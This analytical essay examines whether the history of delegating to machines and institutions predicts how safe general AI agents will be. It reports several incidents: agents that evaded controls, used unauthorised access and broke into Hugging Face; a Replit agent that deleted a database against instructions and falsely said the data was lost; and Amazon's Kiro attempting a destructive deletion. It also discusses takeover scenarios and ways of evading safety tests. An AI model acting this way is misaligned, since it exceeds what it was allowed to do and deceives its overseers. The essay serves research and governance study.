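Nobody can yet measure the net benefit of general AI agents, so people who argue about more capable ones often reason from older technologies and institutions. Such an argument needs an explanation of why earlier delegation went well or badly, and a reason to expect the same of advanced AI. Both sides accept most of the historical facts but disagree about what kept people in charge and whether it will last.

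### Owning software that is better than its owner

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* comes from a research project that Katja Grace co-founded ("x-risk" means existential risk, such as human extinction). In outline, it runs:

1. AI systems will become much better than people at making decisions.
2. People will therefore give them most decisions, and the systems will be able to get hold of others by manipulation.
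3. If AI systems make most decisions, people lose control of the future.
4. A future outside human control will be bad by human standards.

The main counterargument on the same page is historical, and it gives a reason to doubt step 3. People already own software that far surpasses them at many tasks, and this doesn't seem to disempower them, even though the software makes many "decisions" while carrying out their wishes. Stability control, for example, decides which wheel to brake in a skid, but the car still goes where the driver wants.

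The software's owners have mostly kept their power, but other people have sometimes lost theirs. Robodebt strengthened the government department that ran it and left benefit recipients to prove that they did not owe the money it demanded. Most of this software also does a task that somebody chose for it. A navigation app finds a better route than its user could, but the user still chooses the destination. So the counterargument shows that a machine can outperform people at a task without taking power from its owner, but it is much weaker evidence about an AI system that also helps decide which tasks are worth doing.

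In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) gives another reason why ability does not necessarily bring power. She argues that people are powerful mainly because they share knowledge and cooperate. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. If she is right, an AI system's influence would depend on whether society lets it own property, earn money or hold a position of trust, and people could refuse.

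That is reassuring about a single clever system, but a company can run thousands of copies that share what they learn. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also used access nobody had given them. Grace partly allows for this, since she expects AI systems to absorb information and coordinate better than people do.

### Fast parts for machines, the whole for people

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", like electricity and the internet. They argue that few tasks need superhuman speed. For those that do, such as running a nuclear reactor, engineers have built narrow automatic tools to handle the fast part, while people control the overall system. They also expect that AI systems won't be much more capable than people who use AI themselves, and that companies with poorly controlled AI will lose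 business. They conclude that people can stay in control without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject both full trust in AI and human approval of every step. They expect approval either to turn into rubber-stamping, which fits the 97% of requests that Claude Code's users approved, or to lose out to faster and less safe competitors. They favor a middle course of auditing, monitoring that alerts a person when a system behaves unexpectedly, and fail-safes that put a faulty system into a safe state. They also recommend "least privilege", a computer security rule that gives a program access only to what its task requires. An agent that books meetings, for example, could read a calendar but not make payments.

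The older record supports these methods, with some qualifications. Protective relays and circuit breakers have worked well in narrow roles. But keeping people in charge of a whole system works only if they know what its parts are doing. At Three Mile Island, the automatic pumps worked, but the people in control of the plant turned them off. In Ohio in 2003, operators could probably have prevented the blackout, but their alarm software had failed.

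The claim about markets rests largely on self-driving cars. Waymo, which expanded cautiously, leads the industry, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit had worse safety practices and are gone. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety caused much of this difference. The sample is small, and Cruise fell behind partly because regulators took away its licence, so the example is evidence for regulation at least as much as for competition. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that companies in mining, meatpacking and early aviation competed by neglecting safety until the law made them bear the cost.

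Liability law can affect whether a company invests in safety. Suppose that a safety measure costs a company $10 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 3% to 1%. The measure is worth buying because it prevents an average of $20 million of damage a year. A company that has to pay for all the damage will buy it, but one that has to pay for only a quarter won't, because the measure would save it just $5 million a year. Liability is also limited by what a company is worth. A company worth $10 billion can't lose more than that, whether its accident does $10 billion of damage or $10 trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor see this danger in a company so large that its failure would cause much else to fail, and recommend preventing such concentration of power.

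They leave out military AI because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. They compare AI with nuclear technology, where countries raced to build weapons but not power stations, whose accidents mostly harm the country that has them. They therefore see no clear reason for a race to deploy unsafe civilian AI. Their argument doesn't cover Patriot batteries or nuclear warning systems, where a mistake can do the most harm and no customer can take business elsewhere.

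*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a Substack essay by oliviahelens, objects that electricity may be the wrong comparison for AI, because AI can do the thinking that earlier tools only helped people do. It also argues that AI companies have a reason to tolerate errors if they believe they must reach very capable AI first, and that a single serious failure could be enough. The essay adds that AI already has access to consequential decisions, for example through its wide use in the American military.

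The objection about electricity is hard to settle, since a technology without precedent has no record to show that it is dangerous either. The point about a single failure is stronger, because companies and regulators learned from crashes that they survived, and market penalties arrive only after the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a system has to behave well in minor roles before anyone gives it major ones. For example, a robot that stole paperclips when sent to buy them would not get a more important job. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after poor test results fits this account, but the break-in at Hugging Face fits it less well because the test itself caused the harm.

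oliviahelens also attacks the prediction that AI won't be much more capable than people who use it. The former world chess champion Garry Kasparov long argued that a person and a computer together would beat the best computer, but by about 2013 the person no longer added anything. Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as a special case in which speed matters, and predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. The essay cites a projection by the Forecasting Research Institute in which AI matches the best human forecasters by mid-2027. Matching them would not refute the prediction, but beating them clearly would. If the prediction fails, auditing and fail-safes would still be useful, but people would have more trouble judging whether they were working.

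### Corporations under control, and states less so

Corporations offer a different comparison, because they can already do things no individual could. Grace starts from a common argument that advanced AI systems will probably pursue goals, that those goals will probably conflict with human ones, and that the systems will be powerful enough to take control of the future. She then applies the same argument to corporations. They pursue goals because doing so is profitable, nobody knows how to make their goals match what people want, and together they have enormous power. Yet few people expect them to end human civilisation. If the argument is wrong about corporations, it is missing something.

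Grace anticipates the replies that corporations consist of people who can restrain them, or that they aren't intelligent or consistent enough to be so dangerous. She answers that people who argue that AI is dangerous should then state the difference that matters. Her comparison doesn't show that advanced AI would be safe, and she still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern.

Corporations are also a selective example, because the most powerful states, such as the United States and China, are far more powerful than any company. States have built nuclear arsenals that could kill a large part of humanity, and have had false alarms of nuclear attack, like the one Stanislav Petrov faced in 1983. The Chinese government's policies caused a famine between 1959 and 1961 that killed tens of millions of people. No state has ever ruled everyone, and even the worst governments have eventually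 fallen or changed, but the record of states is still much less comforting than that of corporations.

Corporations have the better record partly because states don't let them keep armies or nuclear weapons. When a state did let a company keep an army, the result was worse. The English East India Company had an army of about 200,000 in the early nineteenth century and ruled much of India until the British government took over in 1858. A company's good behavior under a stronger authority is weak evidence of how an AI system would behave if nobody could overrule it. States are a closer comparison for such a system, because only other states and their own citizens can check them.

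### Artificial agents or ways of organising people

David Runciman, a British political theorist, argues in *The Handover* (2023) that advanced AI would be a second handover. The first was to modern states and corporations, which he describes as artificial decision-makers that people began building a few hundred years ago. They have powers no individual has, and they can outlive everyone in them. The British state, for example, repaid the last of its First World War bonds in 2015, long after the ministers who issued them had died. Runciman credits states and corporations with making people richer, safer and healthier, but thinks they could still destroy us. He also thinks much depends on how AI combines with the states and corporations that already hold power.

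Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans use some of the same history in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), but they consider it a mistake to treat large AI models as intelligent agents in the making. A later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that builds on this work compares the models to markets and bureaucracies, which help people coordinate by reducing a complicated world to simple summaries. A price summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know, and a census summarises a population. A language model summarises a vast body of text and so connects its users with the people who wrote it.

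| | Runciman | Farrell and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What a state or corporation is | An artificial agent that makes decisions | A technology for coordinating people, with no intentions of its own |
| What AI is | A new kind of artificial decision-maker | A new technology of the same sort as markets and bureaucracies |
| What the past shows | Artificial agents brought great benefits and great dangers | Such technologies solved some problems, worsened others and shifted power between groups |
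| What to watch | How AI joins with states and corporations | What the summaries leave out, and who loses by it |

On Runciman's view, Robodebt was a case of a state acting against its citizens, and the question is who could have held it to account. On the other view, a bureaucracy replaced fortnightly earnings with a yearly average, which harmed people whose earnings varied. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second better explains who was harmed. The essay warns of a similar problem in AI models, because training them to do well on average tends to make them worse in rare situations.

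The view of AI as a social technology fits agents less well. A market does not plan ways around a trading rule, though people in it may. The agents at OpenAI looked for ways around the controls on them, found some and told one another about them. Farrell and colleagues could reply that this was a statistical model reproducing patterns in human text, without wanting anything. That may be right, but the break-in did not require the agents to want anything. Safety depends on whether a system keeps looking for another route when someone blocks the first one.

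Runciman's comparison has a different weakness. Calling both states and AI systems artificial agents obscures the fact that a state relies on people to carry out its decisions, while an AI system may not. A state that decides on a war needs soldiers to fight it and officials to raise the money, and these people can refuse.

### Institutions that needed people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, build their whole argument on this need for people. They worry less about an AI system that seizes power than about people slowly losing influence as AI replaces them. Their argument has six claims:

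1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems can't run without human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
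5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can spread to the rest.
6. If they all drift away from what people want, people could lose the power to influence events, and perhaps even to feed themselves.

The argument from history depends mainly on the second claim. About 60% of American national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so companies have had to please people as workers and as customers. Governments needed educated workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers, which gave them reasons to build schools and extend the vote. Even a dictator needs people to enforce his orders. In 1917, troops in the Russian capital mutinied instead of continuing to fire on protesters, and the tsar abdicated within days.

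Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that needs its people less to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments are often less responsive to their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year in taxes, $80 billion of it from ordinary people. If half of them refuse to pay, the government loses $40 billion and has to negotiate. If AI companies later pay $90 billion of the total, the same protest costs the government only $5 billion.

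The third claim is a reason the older record might not carry over. Automatic telephone exchanges did one task, and young women who would have been operators found other work. If AI can do nearly every kind of mental work, the people it replaces may have no comparable job to move to. An example of the fourth claim is a social media feed that promotes angry posts because they get replies. The company earns more from a result that many users don't want.

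The fifth claim means that an obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to give everyone an income, could backfire. People could buy what they need, but they would depend on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a mild outcome, in which people are richer than today but have little say, from a severe one, in which AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

This supplies what Grace said was missing from the argument about AI. Corporations have stayed under some control partly because their employees can quit, leak documents or refuse orders, and an AI workforce might do none of these things. Accident rates and trials are also limited evidence about advanced AI, because everyone who used an autopilot or an insulin pump lived in a society that still needed human work.

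But the need for people's labour has not always protected them. From the sixteenth century, landowners in eastern Europe who were short of workers tied peasants to the land by law, and slave owners needed labour too. Workers gained influence mainly where they could withhold their labour or move elsewhere. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work but still have great political influence because they vote, which suggests that people can keep deliberate control without being economically useful. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in states that working people staff and pay for, and nobody has seen a democracy in which hardly anyone works.

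### Whether people would resist

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that such scenarios treat people as onlookers. He says they include only feedback that makes the danger grow, and none that checks it as a governor does. He reasons that new technologies have repeatedly provoked organised resistance, that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened, and that countries with different institutions will respond differently. He therefore thinks a slow, unopposed slide into powerlessness everywhere is unlikely. Fear of advanced AI might change how it develops before it exists, much as a rumour can bring down a sound bank if enough customers withdraw their money.

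His main historical examples are the Luddites, who broke textile machines in England in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. He admits that their direct effects were often short-lived. The Luddites lost, and Parliament made breaking the machines punishable by death. The farm workers did better, and the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that threshing machines did not return on their former scale. More recently, the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 won limits on how studios can use AI.

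Kulveit and colleagues propose corrections such as taxes on AI revenue, limits on what AI may decide alone and new democratic methods, but they expect competition to weaken such limits because a country that gives up the economic benefits of AI may fall behind one that doesn't. They also expect AI-run police and surveillance to make protest less effective. Jedlička says they use this possibility to avoid describing serious conflict.

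The strength of Jedlička's objection therefore depends largely on timing. The Hollywood writers had leverage because studios still needed their scripts, and a strike by people whom nobody needs would achieve little. The objection is strong if people resist while their work still matters, but if the benefits keep most people content until it no longer does, resistance may come too late. Jedlička also notes that a failed revolt can strengthen the side it opposes. And he warns against survivorship bias, the error of judging a danger only by those who survived it. Societies have so far escaped most of their technological traps, but that does not guarantee they would do so with AI more intelligent than people.

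### Dependence that nobody can undo

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) how people could lose control without any revolt or takeover. A company hands a decision to AI because this saves time or money, and its competitors have to follow. People then lose the skill to do the work, and other systems come to rely on the AI. Eventually, switching it off would do so much damage that nobody dares. The paper compares this to the power grid, which no country could shut down without enormous harm. Armed forces face even more pressure to adopt AI, because a force without it might be no match for one that has it.

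Suppose that delegation causes an average net loss of L a year, that going back to human decisions costs R once, and that managers look T years ahead. Going back pays only if

L·T > R

The hypothetical organisation that lost $2 million a year from common failures would lose $40 million over 20 years. If it could rehire its experienced staff for $10 million soon after delegating, it should do so. If it waited ten years and then had to spend $100 million training new people from scratch, it would do better to keep the machine, even though the machine is as bad as before. Foresight would have helped, but each step towards dependence looked sensible to managers at the time.

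The older record includes both reversals and near-permanent dependence. Countries left the gold standard, but nobody has gone back to manual telephone exchanges or to power grids without relays. Hardly anyone regrets this, because those machines do what people want and have no aims that could change. Dependence alone is therefore not a loss of control worth fearing. It becomes dangerous if the system gets worse or turns out to pursue something other than what people want, and stopping it would be too disruptive. Hendrycks and colleagues are right that stopping tends to become harder, but this isn't inevitable. A company can keep it manageable by paying some people to go on doing the work, although competitors that don't will have lower costs.

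### Too much trust early, too little later

The AI Futures Project expects the people in charge of powerful AI programs to make a trust handoff too early, while the danger still outweighs the benefit, and a decision handoff too late, keeping a human in the loop long after doing so mostly slows things down. Between the two handoffs, AI systems could be running their own data centres and improving themselves, so that they could take over if they chose to, while people still refused to let them work on problems they could solve. The group says it isn't confident in this forecast.

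Older cases include both mistakes. Michigan let its software issue fraud accusations before anyone had checked whether they were true. Spain's grid operators were still switching shunt reactors by hand in 2025, when the voltage rose too fast for them to respond. But different organisations made these mistakes with different machines, so the cases don't show that one organisation would make both with the same AI system, or in that order.

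The project's draft gives reasons why leaders might accept an early handoff of trust to AI systems. Two countries in an arms race may each believe AI would manage the crisis better than they can. They might also want AI systems to enforce a treaty, if they trust suitably trained systems to keep promises more than they trust each other's politicians. Both reasons assume that someone can tell whether the systems are trustworthy, but leaders would struggle to check this in a hurry.

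One commenter on the draft thought it could be right to trust AI systems even if there was a serious chance they were plotting against people, as long as every alternative was worse. Kokotajlo replied that he had allowed for worse alternatives, but that people shouldn't treat trusting untrustworthy AI as reasonable just because somebody will probably do it. The argument for going ahead depends on estimating how bad the alternatives are, and leaders in an arms race have a strong incentive to exaggerate how bad they are.

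The commenter who found both kinds of handoff vague added that nobody could prove such a forecast wrong. The vagueness also makes it easy to defend the modest claim that AI systems running an economy could together cause great harm, and then switch to the bolder claim that a reckless handover is inevitable. The commenter preferred to ask how much oversight remains and whether power lies with one AI system or several competing ones. Outsiders could check those things more easily, for example by counting how many of a company's code changes a person still reviews.

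Another comment casts doubt on the forecast that decisions will move late. A president could make every decision personally but rely on an AI system for all the briefings and analysis. Formally nothing would have changed, but studying the briefings would be a better way to predict the decisions than studying the president. If leaders come to rely on AI in this way, the decision handoff could happen as early as the trust handoff, with no clear moment at which people could object.

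## How far the record can be extended to general AI

Someone who cites autopilots to argue that advanced AI will be safe, or Robodebt to argue that it won't, is reasoning by analogy. Philosophers have proposed standards for such arguments. Only some parts of the older record meet those standards when applied to general AI systems, which can do many kinds of mental work.

### What makes an analogy strong

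In an argument from analogy, someone reasons that because two things are alike in some known ways, a further feature of one probably belongs to the other too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), nobody has found a general rule that separates good arguments of this kind from bad ones. Counting similarities doesn't work. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid thought other planets might be inhabited because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. But few of these similarities have much to do with why Earth has life.

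The philosopher Mary Hesse required an analogy's shared features to be causally connected to the feature being inferred, which is slightly too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin noted that lightning resembled laboratory electricity in a dozen ways and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, though he knew of no causal link. Paul Bartha's later standard allows for such cases by requiring only a clear connection of some kind between the shared features and the conclusion in the familiar case, and no critical difference in the new one.

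A closer resemblance can make an argument weaker. Some people take the microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes as a sign that Mars could support life. Mars today resembles Antarctica more than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer, but the microbes are better evidence for life on ancient Mars because cold makes life harder.

To extend the record of delegation to AI, we need to know why delegation went well or badly. Airliners became safer partly because investigators could study one crash while the rest of the fleet kept flying, and manufacturers could then change the design. If this explains the good record, that record is evidence about AI systems whose failures are limited and visible, but much weaker evidence about a system whose first serious failure could be irreversible.

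### How the choice of comparison steers the conclusion

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the American research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these four mainly because influential people were already proposing to govern AI in similar ways. Which precedent fits best depends on how AI develops.

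| If AI is | Closest precedent | What it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very dangerous, expensive to build, and reliant on equipment that inspectors can monitor | Nuclear technology | An international agency |
| Not very dangerous | The internet | Standards that developers agree among themselves |
| Very dangerous but cheap to build | Genetic engineering | Shared rules, worked out with trusted scientific bodies |

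Choosing any of these comparisons therefore means assuming how dangerous AI is, which is disputed. Light regulation worked fairly well for the internet, for example, but the early internet posed no obvious danger to life. Vermeer concludes that AI is "like all these examples, and none of them".

Even the history of a single technology can suggest different lessons for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. One uses Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to argue that secrecy wouldn't give the leading AI developer much extra time to work on safety. Others study the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. Because the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve America's lead, these studies warn against AI agreements that lock in one country's advantage.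 The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 offers a more hopeful lesson, because the superpowers could agree on it once both were vulnerable.

Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy can be useful even where nuclear technology and AI differ, because a failed plan can serve as a warning and the bold proposals of the 1940s can make people consider bolder ones now. That is a good reason to study nuclear history. But people who cite the record of delegation usually want an estimate of how likely an idea is to be right, and the analogy doesn't provide one when used this way.

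### Which features went with good outcomes

The table lists features that might explain why a delegation went well. Kulveit and colleagues think much of people's influence comes from being needed, so the last column shows whether the organisation using the machine still needs people who could object, resign or expose a mistake.

| | Bounded task | Measurable goal | Testable before use | Safe fallback | Accidents lead to corrections | Can act on its overseers | Still depends on human labour |
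| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autopilot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Train protection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Storm barrier | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Unknown | No | Yes |
| Automated trading | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Benefits software | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Slowly | No | Yes |
| Driverless taxi | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
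| General AI agent | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes, so far |

Some of these entries are debatable. An autopilot's fallback is only partly safe because it hands the aircraft to pilots, who may be unprepared, as they were on Air France 447. Engineers test the storm barrier mostly in calm weather. Staff can take over from its computer, but in a storm they might not have time to fix a jammed gate. The barrier has never failed in a storm, so nobody knows how well its managers would learn from an accident.

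A trading firm can measure its profit more easily than the harm its trading program does to the market. It can test the program on its own but not together with other firms' programs. Halting the program is safe, but Knight Capital had no system to do so automatically.

Delegating to benefits software could have been safe, because officials could check a sample of its findings before acting on any, and return to ordinary investigations if the findings were wrong. But governments measured how much money they claimed rather than whether people owed it, and Robodebt continued through years of tribunal rulings against it.

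Companies can test how often a driverless taxi has ordinary crashes, but deaths are too rare to measure this way. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that the system that brings the car to a safe stop can be simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. Stopping is still only partly safe. During a power cut in San Francisco, many driverless cars stopped in the streets. Waymo's software recalls count as corrections, though one of them may not have fixed the problem.

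A programmer can measure whether an agent's code passes a test, but it is harder to measure whether the code will be a burden in five years. Developers can test an agent for dangers they have thought of. They can also stop it, though stopping it doesn't undo a break-in or recall an e-mail. OpenAI tightened its controls after the attack on Hugging Face, and another agent got around restrictions two months later. Agents count as able to act on their overseers because the agents in the attack also gained access to OpenAI's research systems.

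Among the older cases, good outcomes are most closely associated with a measurable goal and correction after accidents. Benefits software, the clearest failure, matched or beat the autopilot on the other features. Automated trading, whose results are mixed, also has a goal that leaves out part of the harm. The table does not include cost, so train protection scores best even though it was poor value for money.

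Six cases are too few to establish this from the table alone. If each of the seven columns had one odd entry in a random row, there would be a 72% chance that at least one column singled out benefits software. The individual histories are better evidence because they show how the lack of the feature led to harm. For example, Robodebt's officials had no count of false debts that could have alarmed them.

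The last two columns are the same for all six older cases. None of the machines could look for ways around its supervisors, and all of them were used by organisations that needed people. The record therefore can't show what happens when either feature changes. These two features may be the most important differences between older automation and advanced AI.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a delegated system has run for ten years without a common failure. If the yearly chance of one is q and the years are independent, the chance of a clean decade is (1 − q)¹⁰. This is 5% when

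q = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

So the 95% upper bound on the yearly chance is about 26%. The 3/n shortcut used earlier for medical trials would give 30%, but *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it only for n above 30.

The hypothetical organisation from the opening section gains if common failures happen once in 50 years (2% a year) and loses if they happen once in 25 (4% a year). The chance of a decade without one is 82% at the lower rate and 66% at the higher. After such a decade, a manager who first thought the two rates equally likely should put 55% on the lower one. Reaching 95% would take about 143 years without a common failure, and even a system with the lower rate would have only a 6% chance of going that long without one.

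A high upper bound doesn't show that a system is dangerous. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using a 95% bound to be cautious can lead to worse decisions later. With a bound of 26% and damage of $200 million, the organisation would budget for $52 million of losses a year and reject every system with a ten-year record, including excellent ones. The paper recommends combining the record with whatever else is known.

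Zhao and colleagues offer a careful way to do this. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the yearly failure rate is at most 0.1%. The method then assumes the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with that statement. After n clean years, the confidence that the rate is below a limit p is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

where θ is the initial confidence (0.9) and ε is the rate it refers to (0.001). With p at the break-even rate of 3%, ten clean years raise the confidence from 90% to only 92%. Nearly all of it was there before the system started, and came from knowing how engineers had designed and checked it. They can justify that kind of confidence for a train's brakes much more easily than for an AI model whose workings they can't fully inspect.

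A clean record is also weaker evidence after an update, because the new version may fail at a different rate. Aviation deals with this by putting new aircraft into service gradually. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that an airliner may make only about 1,000 test flights before certification, whereas the A320 family had already made over 62 million flights. The tests need to justify only the first months of service with a few aircraft, and those months help to justify the next step. Gradual introduction works less well for AI agents, because a company can give a new model to millions of users at once and replace it before it has built up much of a record.

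Even a perfect safety test result supports a much weaker claim if the agent can keep its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps, in which an agent has failed ten out of ten tests at each step. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it could make 169 attempts at single steps before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If it keeps its progress, it could make only 10. An agent with a 10% chance of passing each step would need about 11,000 attempts on average to finish if it had to start over after each failure, and 40 if it kept its progress. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared what they had learned, which is closer to keeping progress.

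This calculation assumes that an agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in real use than in the test, which the test cannot confirm. Other calculations assume that errors are independent, but agents' errors may not be. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) studied records of coding agents and of agents under conflicting instructions. They predicted later errors better when they took earlier ones into account, probably in part because an agent reuses its own mistaken claims. The coding comparison rested on only 52 errors with provisional labels. If the pattern holds, a thousand error-free steps from a few sessions are weaker evidence of reliability than a thousand independent ones. An agent's first error would also be a good reason for supervisors to check its next steps more closely.

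### The cases that people forget and remember

Companies withdraw many failed machines without publishing anything, so the machines still in use make delegation look better than it was. Disasters make it look worse, because investigators write reports about them and people remember them for decades.

Suppose organisations delegate 100 decisions to machines. Sixty delegations work, 30 disappoint and end quietly, and 10 end in disaster. Someone who studies only the machines still in use will find just the 60 successes, and someone who reads only official inquiries will find just the 10 disasters. Combining the two sources still leaves out the 30 that ended quietly, so the success rate appears to be 86% (60 out of 70) when it is actually 60%.

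Long accident series and natural experiments share the first bias because they mostly cover technologies that spread. Randomised trials are less affected, provided that researchers publish their failures, because researchers choose the cases before they know the results.

Collections of AI incidents are selective too. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) gathers 52 incidents involving AI agents and language models between March 2016 and January 2026, and sorts them by which part of the surrounding software could have prevented each one. This helps find missing safeguards, but it doesn't show how often agents fail or how often the same safeguards worked. It is also easier to identify the right safeguard after an accident than before.

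*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes that organisations record how many tasks their agents attempted, declined or abandoned, and how many tasks people had to correct or reverse. This would capture little-known failures as well as famous ones. Companies already have much of this information, but few have a reason to publish it.

Safeguards also survive for reasons unrelated to how well they work. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* notes that the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons were the ones states would accept, rather than the most foolproof ones. Copying them for AI may therefore mean copying a political compromise of the 1960s. Nuclear history happened only once, so nobody can check whether stricter rules would have done better or collapsed.

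### Tools, institutions or new kinds of agent

The probability we assign to an event depends on which group of past cases we compare it with, and often several groups seem reasonable. Statisticians call this the reference-class problem. A 60-year-old who smokes and runs marathons has one life expectancy as a smoker and another as a runner. An insurer with enough data could look up people who do both, but there are no earlier general AI systems to use for comparison.

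If general AI is more like a tool, the older record is mostly encouraging. We should expect better average performance, gradual improvement and occasional failures shared across many systems. If it is more like an institution, such as a company or state, we should expect large benefits along with serious abuses, especially where nobody can overrule it.

Cases are hardest to find for the group of new kinds of agent. The arrival of modern humans went badly for many other large animals, but those animals hadn't designed or tested us. New employees are also agents with their own aims, and most of them do little harm, but they join an organisation one at a time and live under the same laws as everyone else. The choice of case within this group affects the forecast as much as the choice of group.

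Averaging the groups doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of grave harm is 0.1% if AI resembles tools, 5% if it resembles institutions and 30% if it resembles new agents. Someone who gives these views weights of 60%, 30% and 10% gets an overall chance of about 4.6%. About two-thirds of that comes from the view they consider least likely, which also has the least evidence behind its number.

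It helps to ask narrower questions and answer each with evidence from cases where the same cause is at work. Experiments with older tools are good evidence on whether people will pay attention to an AI system that rarely fails. Institutions are a better guide to whether a company will admit that its system is harming people. Neither shows whether a capable system will look for another route when someone blocks the first, so that evidence has to come from AI agents.

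### A first test on the agents of 2026

The lessons about people have carried over well to AI. People who had to approve an agent's commands missed most of the dangerous ones, as supervisors of older automation often had. Reviewers at one software company couldn't keep up with AI-written code, just as AT&T's billing and service had delayed automatic exchanges. Early warning signs at OpenAI didn't prevent the attack on Hugging Face, just as the earlier incident in Ohio hadn't prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. These analogies meet Bartha's standard because the causes, limited attention and poor communication, don't depend on what kind of machine people supervise.

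Some older safeguards also worked. Developers could still stop training or withhold a model, and an automatic check outside the agent caught most of the dangerous commands that people missed.

Isolation was a weaker protection. A protective relay stays isolated because it has no way to get out, but OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation and worked together, so running the copies separately didn't limit the damage. The harm came from testing before use, which was one of the best protections in the older record.

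Written instructions also proved unreliable. Yan and colleagues recount that in July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite its user's repeated instructions restricting changes, then wrongly reported that nobody could recover the data. Limits on what an agent can access are stronger than instructions, if people set them correctly. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* reports that Amazon's coding agent Kiro tried to delete and recreate part of a cost-tracking service before a 13-hour disruption. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls rather than AI. The controls and the agent may both have been at fault, because tighter controls would probably have stopped the agent, and a more cautious agent wouldn't have needed them.

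The worst of these incidents happened in hacking tests, which are a poor guide to ordinary work. But in the Replit case, an agent ignored a restriction during ordinary work.

Engineers gave autopilots harder jobs as the autopilots became more capable, which was reasonable because the engineers could check the harder jobs too. That practice may need to change for general AI. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues that a more capable agent may deserve less authority if its actions are hard to verify, while a narrow agent with strong evidence behind it may deserve wide use within its task. A company following this advice might let a modest agent process thousands of routine refunds by itself, but require approval before a much more capable one redesigns the refund system.
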